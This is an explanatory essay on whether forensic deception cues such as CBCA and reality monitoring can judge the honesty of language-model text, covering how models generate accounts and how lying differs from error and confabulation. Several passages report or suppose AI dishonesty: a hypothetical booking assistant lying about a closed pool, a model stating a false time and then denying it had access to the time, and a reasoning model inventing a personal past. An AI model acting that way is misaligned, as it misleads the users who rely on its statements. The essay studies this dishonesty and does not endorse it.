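# Why Memory-Based Deception Cues Presuppose an Author Who Experienced the Events, and Which Cues Can Be Used on Language Model Text

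## What forensic statement analysis looks for, and how a language model writes

Forensic statement analysis is the practice of judging, from the content of an account, whether its author lived through the events in it. Psychologists, who developed it for human witnesses, look for cues, which are features they expect to be more common in honest accounts than in lies, or the reverse. Language models now also write first-person accounts. In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write positive reviews of Chicago hotels. One quoted review praises a spacious, clean room and adds, "The bed was comfortable and I slept like a baby every night".

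A reader judging whether that review is honest has a few details to go on: a bodily sensation, a stretch of time, and some contentment. In a human guest's review, these would be weak signs of a real stay because they fit almost any hotel. Their value as evidence in the machine's review depends on why people associate such details with honesty, and the reason differs from cue to cue.

### The Undeutsch hypothesis and the 19 criteria

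The oldest reason is that an account based on memory of a lived experience should differ in content and quality from an invented one (Amado, Arce and Fariña, 2015). This is called the Undeutsch hypothesis, after the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, who proposed it in 1967.

Forensic statement analysis grew out of court cases in which a child reported sexual abuse, the accused denied it, and there was no other witness or physical evidence. In 1954 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that courts could call psychologists or psychiatrists to assess the credibility of such testimony. Over the following decades, experts in Germany and Sweden listed features that, in their casework, seemed to distinguish true accounts from false ones. They drew up these lists before there was a theory to explain them. The hypothesis that true and false accounts differ does not by itself explain why they differ,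 or limit the age of the witness or the length of the statement to which it applies.

*Criteria-based Statement Analysis* (Steller and Koehnken, 1989) merged the lists into 19 criteria, and scoring a transcript against them became known as Criteria-Based Content Analysis, or CBCA. Each criterion found in a statement counts towards its truth, but a missing one is not evidence of a lie, since an honest witness may be young or inarticulate. The table uses the original five groups, as reprinted in *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* (Maier, Niehaus and colleagues, 2018). The examples come from an imaginary witness, a hotel guest who tells the police that a man entered her room at night and took her bag.

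| Group | Criterion | How it might look in the guest's account |
|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | 1. Logical consistency | The times, the lock and the layout of the room fit together |
| | 2. Unstructured production | She starts with the missing bag, jumps back to check-in, then to a noise at the door |
| | 3. Quantity of details | She describes the room, the man and the minutes afterwards at length |
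| Specific contents | 4. Contextual embedding | It happened after the bar closed, the night before an early train |
| | 5. Description of interactions | She sat up, he stepped back, she reached for the lamp |
| | 6. Reproduction of conversation | "He said 'wrong room', and I said 'then go'" |
| | 7. Unexpected complication | The lamp stayed dark because her key card was not in its slot |
| Peculiarities of content | 8. Unusual details | The man wore one glove |
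| | 9. Superfluous details | A cookery programme was playing next door |
| | 10. Accurately reported details not comprehended | She found a strip of stiff plastic by the door and took it for litter |
| | 11. Related external associations | He muttered that the hotel across the road had been easier |
| | 12. Accounts of subjective mental state | She took him for the porter and felt foolish for being scared |
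| | 13. Attribution of perpetrator's mental state | He seemed more frightened than she was |
| Motivation-related content | 14. Spontaneous corrections | "It was the second night, no, the third" |
| | 15. Admitting lack of memory | She cannot recall whether she bolted the door |
| | 16. Raising doubts about one's own testimony | "I know this sounds invented" |
| | 17. Self-deprecation | She calls herself stupid for leaving the bag in view |
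| | 18. Pardoning the perpetrator | "He probably needed the money" |
| Offence-specific elements | 19. Details characteristic of the offence | The theft follows a pattern familiar to detectives and little known to the public |

A few of these are counterintuitive. For Steller and Koehnken, a structured, chronological presentation usually points to fabrication, though most people would take an orderly story as a sign of truth. In the example for Criterion 10, the guest does not know, as a detective would, that a strip of stiff plastic can slip a latch, so she could hardly have planted the detail to make her story convincing. Complications can be mundane. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications*, a 2024 training experiment, gives the example of a guest who could not get the air conditioning in a hotel room to work. The quoted lines of the ChatGPT review contain no such complications.

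The list also reflects its origin in child testimony. *I Told You So!*, a 2026 survey of beliefs about verbal cues, left out seven of the 19 criteria because they rarely occur in adults' statements or matter mainly for child witnesses.

The designers of CBCA also did not intend a score to settle a case. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, describe scoring as one stage of a longer procedure. The expert studies the case file, interviews the witness, scores the transcript, and then works through a checklist of other influences on the score. For example, older children score higher than younger ones, and a good interview draws out more than a bad one. CBCA also has no cut-off score. According to Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024), in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, the expert compares the statement with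 what this particular person could be expected to produce, given their age, intelligence and way of telling stories. A rich account therefore proves little if the person could easily have made it up.

To explain why a remembered event should leave these marks, Maier and colleagues start from two things that a truth teller has, a memory of the event and the conviction that it happened as told. A liar lacks both and has to compensate.

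The liar uses general knowledge in place of the memory. Iffland and colleagues contrast episodic memory, which holds particular events from a person's own past, with semantic memory, which holds facts and scripts. A script is a person's expectations about how a certain kind of event usually goes. Most adults have a script for a hotel stay, with a clean room, a comfortable bed and a good night's sleep. An account that someone builds from this script will contain those things, but it will probably lack the key card and the single glove because the script doesn't include them.

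Criteria 14 to 18 rest on the idea that liars manage the impression they make by leaving out corrections, memory gaps and self-reproach, for fear of sounding unreliable. Maier and colleagues tested this by asking 135 people to rate how useful each criterion would be to someone trying to lie convincingly. The participants saw most of the memory-related criteria, such as the time and place of the event, as helpful. They would avoid most of the others, except self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator. So liars want to include ordinary details of time and place, and those criteria can only work if liars, lacking the memory, supply them less well.

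The cues also depend on what happened. Schemmel, Maier and Volbert (2020), in *Verbal Baselining*, point out that truth tellers can reproduce a conversation only if one took place, and can report something unusual only if there was something unusual to notice. An honest review of an uneventful weekend may therefore read much like the script.

### Reality monitoring

Reality monitoring began as laboratory research into how people distinguish their own memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only imagined. For example, someone may be unsure whether they locked the door or only meant to. Vrij and colleagues trace the standard answer to a 1981 paper by the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye.

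A perceived event reaches memory through the senses, so the memory tends to include sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touch. Because the event happened in a place and over time, the memory also includes spatial details (where people and objects were in relation to each other) and temporal details (what came first, how long it lasted). An imagined event is produced by thinking, and the memory of it tends to include traces of that thinking, which Johnson and Raye call cognitive operations. Vrij and colleagues give the example of a speaker who reasons that they must have had a coat on because it was a very cold night. Someone who remembered the coat, rather than inferring it, might have mentioned its weight or its wet collar.

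Lie detection researchers then applied the theory to other people's accounts, reasoning that if people can sort their own memories by these qualities, a reader might be able to sort someone else's account by them. The version in use has eight criteria. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* that only one of these, cognitive operations, counts as a sign of lying. Applying the theory to another person's account also requires assuming that people who tell the truth are recalling an event they experienced, and that people who lie are recalling one they imagined.

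That assumption is doubtful, because people often lie by changing one part of a true story. A man who wants an alibi for Saturday can describe the hotel he really stayed in on Friday, including its smells and sounds. Vrij and colleagues observe that liars give fewer sensory and contextual details even in these mixed stories, which the theory has trouble explaining. They also describe an experiment in which truth tellers and liars carried out the same mission. The liars had to lie only about why they had gone, and the interviewer never asked about that, so they could have described everything they did truthfully. They still reported fewer details than the truth tellers. A missing memory cannot explain the difference, since the liars had carried out the mission themselves, and they seem instead to have been unwilling to say much.

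### Checkable details and mental effort

Two further accounts of lying are based on that unwillingness and on the effort that lying takes. According to the verifiability approach, liars know that people believe detailed stories but also that an investigator may check the details, so they may give plenty of details that nobody can check. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, compare a burglary suspect who was alone in her kitchen at the time with one who was on the number 25 bus, where the driver, other passengers or perhaps a camera might confirm the alibi.

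The method is to count the details that an investigator could check. Vrij and colleagues include activities that the speaker carried out with or in front of a named person, that a camera recorded, or that left a trace such as a phone call or a receipt. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, from 2026, has a looser definition, under which a detail is verifiable if it is linked to a specific person, place or time. The stricter definition seems the better guide, because "in the kitchen at nine" names a place and a time but gives an investigator no way to check it.

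According to the theory, the cue works as long as the speaker expects that someone might check the details, even if nobody does. Interviewers can strengthen that expectation by asking for details they can verify. The lines from the ChatGPT review contain no date, room number or member of staff.

The cognitive load account holds that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent with itself and with whatever the listener may know. Vrij and colleagues add that liars take their credibility less for granted than truth tellers do, so they also monitor their own demeanour and the interviewer's reactions. On this account, lies should be shorter and less elaborate than the truth, because a simpler story takes less effort. Loconte and colleagues list features that software can measure to detect this difference, including the number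 of words, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

Interviewers can also add to the load by asking for the story in reverse order or setting a second task, hoping that a liar has less capacity to spare. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, people stated true or false opinions on matters such as capital punishment, and half of them also had to remember a car's licence plate. The speech of liars and truth tellers differed more in the half that had to remember the plate. Unexpected questions work in a similar way. Loconte and colleagues describe someone using a false identity who has learned the name and date of birth but probably never prepared an answer about the zodiac sign. The impostor has to work out a sign that the real owner of the birthday already knows, and tends to answer more slowly and with more inconsistencies.

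On average, these cues detect lies in people somewhat better than chance, but Brennen and Magnussen think none of the methods is ready to be used to decide whether a particular person is lying.

### How a language model produces an account

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, where tokens are words and parts of words. Developers start with an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The target is the next token whether the passage is true or false, so the network learns how hotel reviews are written from both genuine and fake ones.

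Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if people or automatic checks scored them highly. After this stage the model follows instructions and holds a conversation. The scoring can favour accuracy, but also anything else the raters like, including warmth and confidence.

To write, the model takes in a prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ after a prompt c is the product of these steps:

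P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After "I slept like a", the tokens for "baby" and "log" have a high probability and those for "wardrobe" a very low one. These probabilities are enough to produce the sentence in the review. Many current models plan or reason in working text before they answer, and the same loop generates that text.

The people who run the model determine some of what a forensic rater would score. Giorgi and colleagues asked for positive reviews of 120 words and got reviews that averaged about 137. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 1, and applied two penalties that make the model less likely to repeat tokens it has already used. The cheerful tone, the length and part of the variety in wording therefore come from the request and the settings. A rater who took length and variety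 as signs of memory would partly be measuring the effects of these choices.

The context window is the text that the model can read while it generates its next words. It holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any supplied documents, and the model's own output up to that point. A product that "remembers" a user from one day to the next typically saves notes and puts them back into the window. The model's account of an event therefore has two possible sources, the text in the window and whatever training has left in the parameters. If a guest pastes in her diary of the weekend, the model can write a review full of true, specific details that the guest, not the model, experienced.

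An agent is a model that can act through other software. It writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that requests an action such as searching a booking site or changing a file. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours. The log of these calls and results is the execution record. When an agent reports that it has booked a room for Friday, someone can check the record to see whether its calls made the booking, but there is no such record to check when a model writes "I slept like a baby".

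### Lie, error and confabulation

An account can be false without being dishonest. Suppose a hotel uses a language model as its booking assistant. A guest asks about the pool, and the assistant says it is open when it is closed.

In one version of the story, the context window contains a notice that the pool is closed. The model's working text mentions the notice and adds that the guest may book elsewhere if told. The model's reply that the pool is open is then a lie, a statement that its author represents as false and makes in order to be believed. "Represents" means that something in the model's processing or written reasoning treats the statement as false and affects what the model writes. It need not imply anything about consciousness.

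Now suppose the notice is out of date and lists the pool as open, and the assistant repeats this. This is an error, a false statement that came from a source that was wrong.

The context window may instead contain nothing about the pool. The assistant still replies that the pool is open, in the same pleasant tone, because hotel pools are generally open in the text it learned from. This is confabulation, a fluent false statement with no sign that its author represents it as false. The word comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with things that never happened, without intending to deceive.

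The guest reads the same sentence every time. To tell the cases apart, one would have to see the notice and the working text.

Forensic psychologists built their cues to separate liars from truth tellers, and people who are wrong in good faith fit neither group well. Maier and colleagues ascribe both memory and conviction to the truth teller. A sincerely mistaken witness has the conviction but lacks an accurate memory. A confabulating model has no memory of the event, and it is unclear whether it has anything like conviction.

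Giorgi and colleagues describe the hotel review as "inherent deception" because an AI cannot have an experience like a human but can write as if it did. The review would deceive a reader who took it for a guest's, but that does not show that the model lied. The people who typed the prompt asked for a review and knew that no stay had taken place, so the model was not trying to make them believe in one. Nothing in the sentence indicates whether the model represented it as false. If somebody then posts the review under a guest's name, that person is lying, but in words they did not choose.

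## Step one: identify what each cue assumes about its author

The hotel guest's mention of the key card that left her lamp dark counts in her favour under CBCA only because a guest who had invented the theft would be less likely to mention it. If truthful and lying guests mentioned key cards equally often, the detail would not help a listener tell them apart. Before applying a cue to a new kind of author, we therefore need to know why it is more common in honest accounts and whether the same reason holds for the new author.

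### The argument in numbered premises

For memory cues, the argument runs as follows.

1. A cue is evidence of honesty only if it is more probable in honest accounts than in lies.
2. When a cue is more probable in honest accounts, something causes the difference. Honest authors and liars differ in some respect, and that respect affects what they say.
3. For memory cues, such as sensory details and unexpected complications, the relevant difference is that the honest author experienced the event and remembers it, and the liar did not.
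4. If an author's honest accounts and lies do not differ in this respect, memory cues will be equally common in both, unless something else drives them apart.
5. A language model has experienced none of the events in its accounts, true or false.
6. So memory cues in a model's account are not evidence of its honesty, unless something else drives them apart.

Premise 5 is a claim about machines and needs checking on machines. Evidence from people bears on the others.

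Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it is easy to forget. Maier and colleagues point out that a criterion can appear in nearly every true statement and still be useless, because its usefulness depends on how often it appears in true statements relative to fabricated ones. For example, almost every account of a hotel stay mentions a room, whether the account is honest or invented.

The whole field works from Premise 2. The 2016 meta-analysis led by Oberlader describes the basic idea of content analysis as the claim that a statement's content depends on the cognitive processes behind it. But true and false statements can also differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on lie-detecting software and found that a quarter of the reports used the same family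 of review datasets. Its genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor and its fake ones from paid crowd workers, so software that separates the two sets may be detecting differences between travellers and crowd workers.

The "unless" in premise 4 matters too. In the experiment where truth tellers and liars carried out the same mission, both groups had the memory, but the liars still gave fewer details. Similarly, a booking assistant might give a pool's opening hours to the minute when the timetable is in its context window, and vaguer hours when it is making them up. Precision would then be a sign of accuracy, even though the assistant has no experience of the pool to remember.

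### How far a score should move a belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on premise 1. Suppose raters score many accounts on some cue, and the scores of the honest accounts and of the lies each form a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread. Let g be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and let x be the score of one particular account, counted in standard deviations from the midpoint between the averages. The honest curve peaks at g/2 and the lying curve at −g/2. The likelihood ratio is the height of the honest curve at x divided by the height of the lying curve:

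LR(x) = exp(−(x − g/2)²/2) ÷ exp(−(x + g/2)²/2) = exp(g·x)

Expanding the squares gives x² and g²/4 in both exponents. These terms cancel, leaving only g·x. Multiplying the odds of honesty before seeing the score by this ratio gives the updated odds.

For the verifiability approach, Loconte and colleagues quote a g of 0.49 from earlier meta-analyses. An account that scores one standard deviation above the midpoint for checkable details therefore has a likelihood ratio of exp(0.49 × 1) = 1.63. A reader who thought honesty and lying equally likely would now have odds of 1.63 to 1, which is a 62% belief that the account is honest. A reader who started at 10% would reach only 15%. Getting from 50% to 95% takes a ratio of 19, which requires a score six standard deviations above the midpoint. Practically no account will score that high.

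If g is 0, the two curves coincide and exp(0 × x) = 1 for every x. Even an account three standard deviations up in vividness then leaves the reader's probability unchanged, which illustrates premise 4. It would be a mistake to apply a g measured in people to an author for whom g is 0. With g = 0.49, the same account would raise the reader's probability from 50% to 81%, even though it provides no evidence.

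Real scores are less tidy than this. Raters often mark a CBCA criterion as present or absent, and the likelihood ratio for finding it is then the share of honest accounts that contain it divided by the share of lies that do. If 30% of honest accounts and 20% of lies contained a spontaneous correction, the ratio would be 1.5. g can also be below 0, in which case high scores point towards lying.

### Sorting the cues by cause

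The common cues have at least five different causes, and each one requires something different of the author.

| Cause | Why honest accounts and lies should differ | Typical cues | What the author must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory trace | The honest author remembers the event, while the liar fills in from general knowledge | Sensory, spatial and temporal details; conversations; unexpected complications | Experienced the events it reports honestly, but not the ones it lies about |
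| Mental effort | Inventing a story and keeping it straight uses up capacity | Short, simple accounts; slips after an unexpected question | Finds lying harder than telling the truth, and has limited capacity |
| Self-presentation | The liar leaves out whatever might sound suspicious | Corrections, admitted memory gaps, doubts about one's own testimony | Wants to be believed, and holds back what it thinks would hurt |
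| Checkability | The liar avoids details that an investigator could disprove | Named companions, receipts, places with cameras | Knows which details are false, and expects that someone may check |
| Consistency across tellings | The honest author returns to one memory, while the liar has to recall an earlier story | Agreement between accounts from different days | Carries something over from one telling to the next |

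Cues in the same row make the same assumption about the author, so if it is false, none of them can be used. Suppose an account contains smells, sounds, a remembered conversation and a key card that did not work. If a human witness wrote it, each of these details is a sign that the witness remembers the events. If the author could not have such a memory, none of the details is evidence of one, however many the account contains.

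The psychologist Günter Köhnken has already done part of this sorting for CBCA. As Maier and colleagues summarise, he divided a liar's work into two tasks. Primary deception is inventing information to replace the missing memory, and secondary deception is presenting the invention so that people believe it. He therefore called some criteria cognitive, because they should be too difficult to make up, and others motivational, because liars should avoid them. Blandon-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) give an example of each: a truthful person is more likely to report accurately what someone said (cognitive) and to doubt their own memory (motivational).

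In 2014 Renate Volbert and Max Steller split the cognitive criteria further into two groups. The first covers what episodic memory supplies, such as times, places, feelings and conversations. Liars supply these too, but should do so less fully. The second covers details that depart from the script for that kind of event, including complications, unusual or superfluous details, and things the witness describes accurately but doesn't understand. Lies should rarely contain any of these. The motivational criteria form a third group.

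Maier and colleagues' survey of what liars would include or avoid fits this division fairly well. On its scale from −2 (would strongly weaken my credibility) to +2, all five of the script-deviant criteria averaged below zero, with unusual and superfluous details close to −1. None of the ten memory-related criteria was significantly below zero, and four were significantly above it. People therefore seem to avoid odd details on purpose, as well as finding them hard to invent. Whether a detail like the glove in the guest's story appears depends on both the author's ability to invent it and the author's willingness to include it. An author who could easily invent gloves might still leave them out to seem credible, or might include them because it has no such worry.

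Volbert and Steller's division also gets some support from a study, cited by Maier and colleagues, of children selected because their invented accounts had scored higher in total than their true ones. Three criteria still distinguished the two kinds of account: complications, related external associations, and details reported accurately but not understood. All three belong to the script-deviant group.

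The motivational criteria can help test the idea that a cue disappears along with its cause. Maier and colleagues' participants would not avoid two of them, self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator, which they rated favourably in a mild scenario, an employee's excuse for being late. In an earlier study with the same kind of questionnaire but a false accusation of rape, participants rated both as harmful. If liars in milder situations do not avoid these criteria, the criteria should not help detect lies there. Laboratory studies mostly use mild situations, and a meta-analysis of adult statements, which Maier and colleagues cite, found that these two criteria were the only ones that failed to separate true accounts from false. In two of ten studies in another review, self-deprecation was more common in the lies. The explanation is plausible, though Maier and colleagues caution that the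 rape scenario differed in both its sexual content and the seriousness of the consequences.

Consistency is the cue with the least support. *¿Son los criterios de realidad válidos para clasificar y discernir entre memorias* (Monteiro, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) describes case law under which a complainant's word can overturn the presumption of innocence only if, among other things, it stays stable over time, and criticises CBCA for not assessing this. Yet CBCA treats a witness who corrects herself within an account ("the second night, no, the third") as more credible, while the same change between two interviews would count against her. An honest witness's memory also fades, and a liar can rehearse, so the cue could point either way depending on how well the liar has prepared.

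### How accurate the cues are in people

The 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues is the largest summary so far of how well software distinguishes people's lies from their honest statements. It covers 289 reports and 6,136 models, of which 3,653 had results suitable for pooling. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), compared with 50% for guessing.

For comparison, the review cites earlier meta-analyses of other methods. Hand-scored CBCA and reality monitoring reach about 70% accuracy, counting verifiable details reaches 59.7%, and single cues that software counts with word lists reach 55.2%. Interviewers who deliberately increase the interviewee's mental load reach 71%, compared with 56% in standard interviews.

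These accuracies fit the same two-curve picture. A rater who calls every account above the midpoint honest and every account below it a lie will be right with probability Φ(g/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Loconte and colleagues use this formula to turn g into accuracy. Using it in reverse, to turn accuracy into g, gives a rough idea of how useful each method is for judging a single account.

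| Method | Accuracy in people | g | Likelihood ratio at x = 1 | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cues from word lists | 55.2% | 0.26 | 1.30 | 56% |
| Verifiable details | 59.7% | 0.49 | 1.63 | 62% |
| CBCA and reality monitoring by hand | 70% | 1.05 | 2.85 | 74% |
| Software models, pooled | 74.4% | 1.31 | 3.71 | 79% |

The methods have little in common, yet the better ones all reach between 70% and 75% accuracy, which Loconte and colleagues suspect is a ceiling. More elaborate software has hardly raised it. Large language models used as lie detectors did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

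Accuracy depended more on how the researchers knew who was lying. In 12% of the reports, they had what the review calls clear and verifiable ground truth: participants described an object, a video or a mock crime, and the researchers could compare the statement with what happened. In the largest group, 38%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth about something in their own lives and assumed they complied. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher in this group, and 5.2 points lower where researchers inferred the lies from something else, such as a court's decision. For the weakest labels, such as readers' impressions, the statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far below chance. Loconte and colleagues advise caution about that figure because nearly all such labels come from one type of online data.

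Accuracy also depended on where the statements came from. Predicted accuracy was 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for offline ones, though the offline estimate has a very wide margin of error. When researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one used to train it, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average, but they tested only 24% of the models this way. The drop can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which software trained to detect false opinions could not detect false intentions.

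The 70% figure for hand-scored methods may also be too high, since researchers have often tested those methods on the same small samples they used to derive their decision rules.

The review excluded deception by language models, so the 3,653 models in its pooled estimate provide no direct evidence about machine authors. If accuracy falls by several points on average when classifiers move from one set of human statements to another, it could easily fall further when they move from human authors to machines. Accuracy alone also doesn't show what a classifier is responding to. One that is 74% accurate might be responding to memory, effort, or the difference between TripAdvisor and a crowdsourcing site.

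### When the liar has a memory too

Premise 3 does not cover liars who alter a true story. In the experiment reported in *True and intentionally fabricated memories* (2013), participants recalled real everyday events and made up false ones, then wrote them down or told them aloud. They typically made up a false memory by recalling a true one and altering it.

The two kinds of memory still differed. The true ones were more vivid, and participants nearly always saw them through their own eyes. In the fabricated ones, they more often watched themselves from outside. But participants reported these qualities themselves, and a reader can't observe them from the text alone. The language of the fabricated accounts suggested greater mental effort. Some of the differences between edited and true memories may therefore come from the effort of editing, and cues that reflect this effort belong in a different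 row of the table.

If the cues depend on memory, they should weaken as a lie retains more of the true memory. *Fact, Fiction or Belief?* (Justice, 2012) found this pattern, partly using staged events. Several features separated true accounts of everyday events from entirely invented ones, but fewer separated them from partly invented ones. For emotional events, no feature reliably separated true accounts from invented ones, which is a problem for methods used mainly in cases of serious crime. Justice also found that people who repeatedly gave a false version of a staged event later had more trouble recalling the real one. A liar who later tells the truth may therefore seem less reliable than someone who was honest from the start.

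Researchers can also use film to separate having information about an event from having lived through it. Monteiro and colleagues asked 30 adults to describe something bad that had happened to them, such as an accident, an operation or a death in the family. The same adults also watched a four-and-a-half-minute video of a burglary and described it as if it had happened to them. When lying, they could therefore draw on many sights, sounds and events in the right order, none of them from their own lives.

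The total CBCA score still separated the accounts, and so did some individual criteria. Other criteria did not separate them, hardly ever occurred, or differed in the opposite direction from the one CBCA predicts. An earlier study with 45 participants, which Monteiro and colleagues cite, also found mixed results. Complications, context, conversations and the perpetrator's state of mind were more common in accounts of lived events, but spontaneous corrections were more common in the accounts taken from video.

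The comparison does not clearly show that living through an event adds something that watching it does not, because a family death and a burglary on film also differ in many other ways, including how many conversations they contain and how much the narrator cares. A better test would have one person live through an event and another watch a recording of it, then ask both to claim it as their own.

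Monteiro and colleagues also point out that much of the laboratory support for CBCA comes from studies in which the "truth tellers" had only watched a video and the liars had made something up. This complicates premise 3, because the criteria separated the two groups even though the truth tellers had not taken part in any event. The truth tellers did have a detailed record of one particular event, which may be enough to produce some of the cues.

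Differences between people also add noise. Schemmel and colleagues had 29 people each give two true and two invented accounts of upsetting events. Speakers' CBCA scores on their two invented accounts correlated at .61, and on their two true accounts at .44. A good part of the score therefore reflects the speaker, who may simply be a fluent storyteller.

The score was less stable in true accounts (.44) than in invented ones (.61), as one would expect if it also depends on what happened, but with so few speakers the difference was not statistically significant. The result is slightly firmer for the criteria that depend most on the event, which were significantly less stable than the total score in true accounts but not in invented ones. This is modest evidence that real events affect honest accounts, as premise 3 requires, and that the effect can be small compared with that of the speaker's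 own habits. CBCA also has a known limit with sincere false memories, where the witness remembers an event that never happened.

### Lies about beliefs

If memory cues depend on the author's memory of an event, they should fail when people lie about something other than an event. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) provides such a test. Its DEFABEL collection contains short arguments for claims that the writer either believes or does not. It has two German parts, with 1,031 and 968 texts, and an English part with 804.

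In the later German part and the English part, each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, for example that camels store fat in their humps and that they store water there. Participants picked the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote an honest argument for that statement and a dishonest one for its opposite, in random order. Participants read beforehand that convincing arguments would earn a bonus and that the texts would appear in a public forum.

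This design keeps lying apart from being wrong: someone who believes that humps hold water, but argues for fat, is giving correct information dishonestly.

Velutharambath and colleagues measured many features of the texts, including length, sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary, emotional words and references to the self. No feature in any of the three parts correlated significantly with lying. Several kinds of classifier, tested on topics that had not appeared in training, performed near chance, and below it on the first German part. Large language models prompted to judge the texts did little better. Their best F1 scores were between .53 and .57, except for one that came from calling every text deceptive. F1 combines the share of lies a classifier catches with how often it is right when it calls a text a lie, and random guessing scored about .50 here.

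The

 cues' failure on DEFABEL is consistent with the argument, since the writers had no event to remember, but the lack of an event cannot by itself explain the failure. The same methods did well on DecOp, an older collection in which people argued for or against their own views on matters such as abortion and euthanasia. Those writers were not describing an event either, yet trained classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.8.

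In DecOp, honest texts tended to be longer and to contain more "I" and "we", while dishonest ones were more negative and referred more to other people. Writers may find it more natural to put themselves into an honest opinion about euthanasia than into a false one, whereas a text about camels gives them little reason to mention themselves. Some of the honest writers may also have been drawing on memories, such as those of a relative's last illness. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that classifiers do well on DecOp because of regularities in how the dataset was created. They suggest that the writers in their own dataset were all trying to persuade, and that a practised argument for a false view reads much like one for a true view.

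They caution that the null result could have come from the features they chose or the way they set up the task, either of which could have hidden real differences. Little was at stake for the writers, and a few participants seem to have used text generators, not all of whom the researchers may have caught. But the cues also look weak in the other collections they examined, where correlations stayed between roughly −0.2 and 0.3. A varied vocabulary, which theory links to honesty, was associated with lying in most of the older collections. Another measure, which is supposed to indicate authenticity, was associated with honesty in opinions but with lying in personal plans and freely chosen statements. In the terms of the formula, g had changed sign, so anyone who applied the cue from one collection to the other would have interpreted it the wrong way round.

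### A narrower version of the third premise

The evidence from people does not contradict premises 1, 2 and 4, but it shows that premise 3 is too simple. Liars often remember something close to what they describe, and people who only watched an event can produce some of the same cues as people who lived through it. Premise 3 is more defensible if it says that memory cues differ to the extent that the honest author has a fuller record of the particular event than the liar. In people, that record is usually a memory of having been there. When the liar's record is nearly as full, as in Justice's partly invented accounts, there are fewer differences to find.

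The opinion texts and the mission experiment also show that a cue can differ between honest and deceptive texts without any difference in memory. So an author's lack of a past is not enough reason to dismiss a cue. But anyone who wants to use the cue must explain what else makes it differ between that author's honest accounts and its lies, and measure how large the difference is.

Under the narrower premise, if a model writes a review from a guest's diary, a CBCA rater could learn from the score that the model had a source. The diary records a particular stay, so a review drawn from it may well mention the key card and the dark lamp, while one written from a bare prompt probably would not. But the model could use the same diary just as well for a review that moved the stay to another hotel.

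## Step two: check whether a language model meets the assumption

A language model has not experienced the events it describes (premise 5), so it lacks the memory that memory cues depend on. It can still get true, specific details from a guest's diary. Tracing one of them from the event to the page, first in a person and then in a model, helps show how strong those details are as evidence.

### How a detail gets from an event into an account

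The hotel guest noticed that the lamp stayed dark without her key card. When the police interview her, she mentions the card because she remembers this. Her general knowledge of hotels and her wish to be believed also shape what she says.

One way to test for such a path is to imagine a different event and leave everything else as it was. If the card had been in its slot, the lamp would have come on and an honest guest would not have reported a dark lamp, but a guest who invented the theft would have told the same story.

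The test is easy to apply to a model. Write c for everything in the context window, θ for the model's parameters, and e for what happened in the hotel room. Then

P(account | c, θ, e) = P(account | c, θ)

The model's context window and parameters determine the probability of any account it might give of an event, so the event can affect the account only if it has already affected one of them. For that to happen, someone or something must have recorded the event in a form that reached the model.

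A similar equation describes a person's account, with her memory in place of c and θ, because she can report last night only from what she remembers. But she remembers the dark lamp because she was in the room, and nobody had to decide it was worth recording, whereas the model's context window and parameters contain the lamp only if somebody wrote about it.

| Author and source | Path to the account | Would the account change if the event had been different? |
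|---|---|---|
| Guest who remembers the night | Event → memory → account | Yes, for whatever she noticed and retained |
| Guest who invents a theft | Script → account | No |
| Model with a bare prompt | Other people's reviews → parameters → account | No |
| Model with the guest's diary | Event → guest's memory → diary → context window → account | Yes, for whatever she wrote down |
| Model writing about a widely reported event | Event → witnesses → published reports → parameters → account | Often, for details that many reports repeat |

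ChatGPT's sentence about sleeping like a baby belongs in the third row. It may resemble something a guest once wrote about a hotel, but no stay at the hotel under review affected it.

A missing path is easy to overlook when the detail is precise, because a person who gives the time to the minute has usually just looked at a clock. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a commercial model that gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm and, when challenged, replied that it had no access to the time.

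### Invented autobiography

When a model writes about its own childhood, it has no experienced event to describe. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (July 2026), Chen mainly studied whether chatbots come to present themselves as a user's only support, but also measured how often a model invents a personal past. In that test, a user described a real experience and invited the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model made up autobiographical details in its working text on 39% of these turns and in its replies on 36%. The inventions included pets, a recent breakup, and a working-class childhood with a particular mother.

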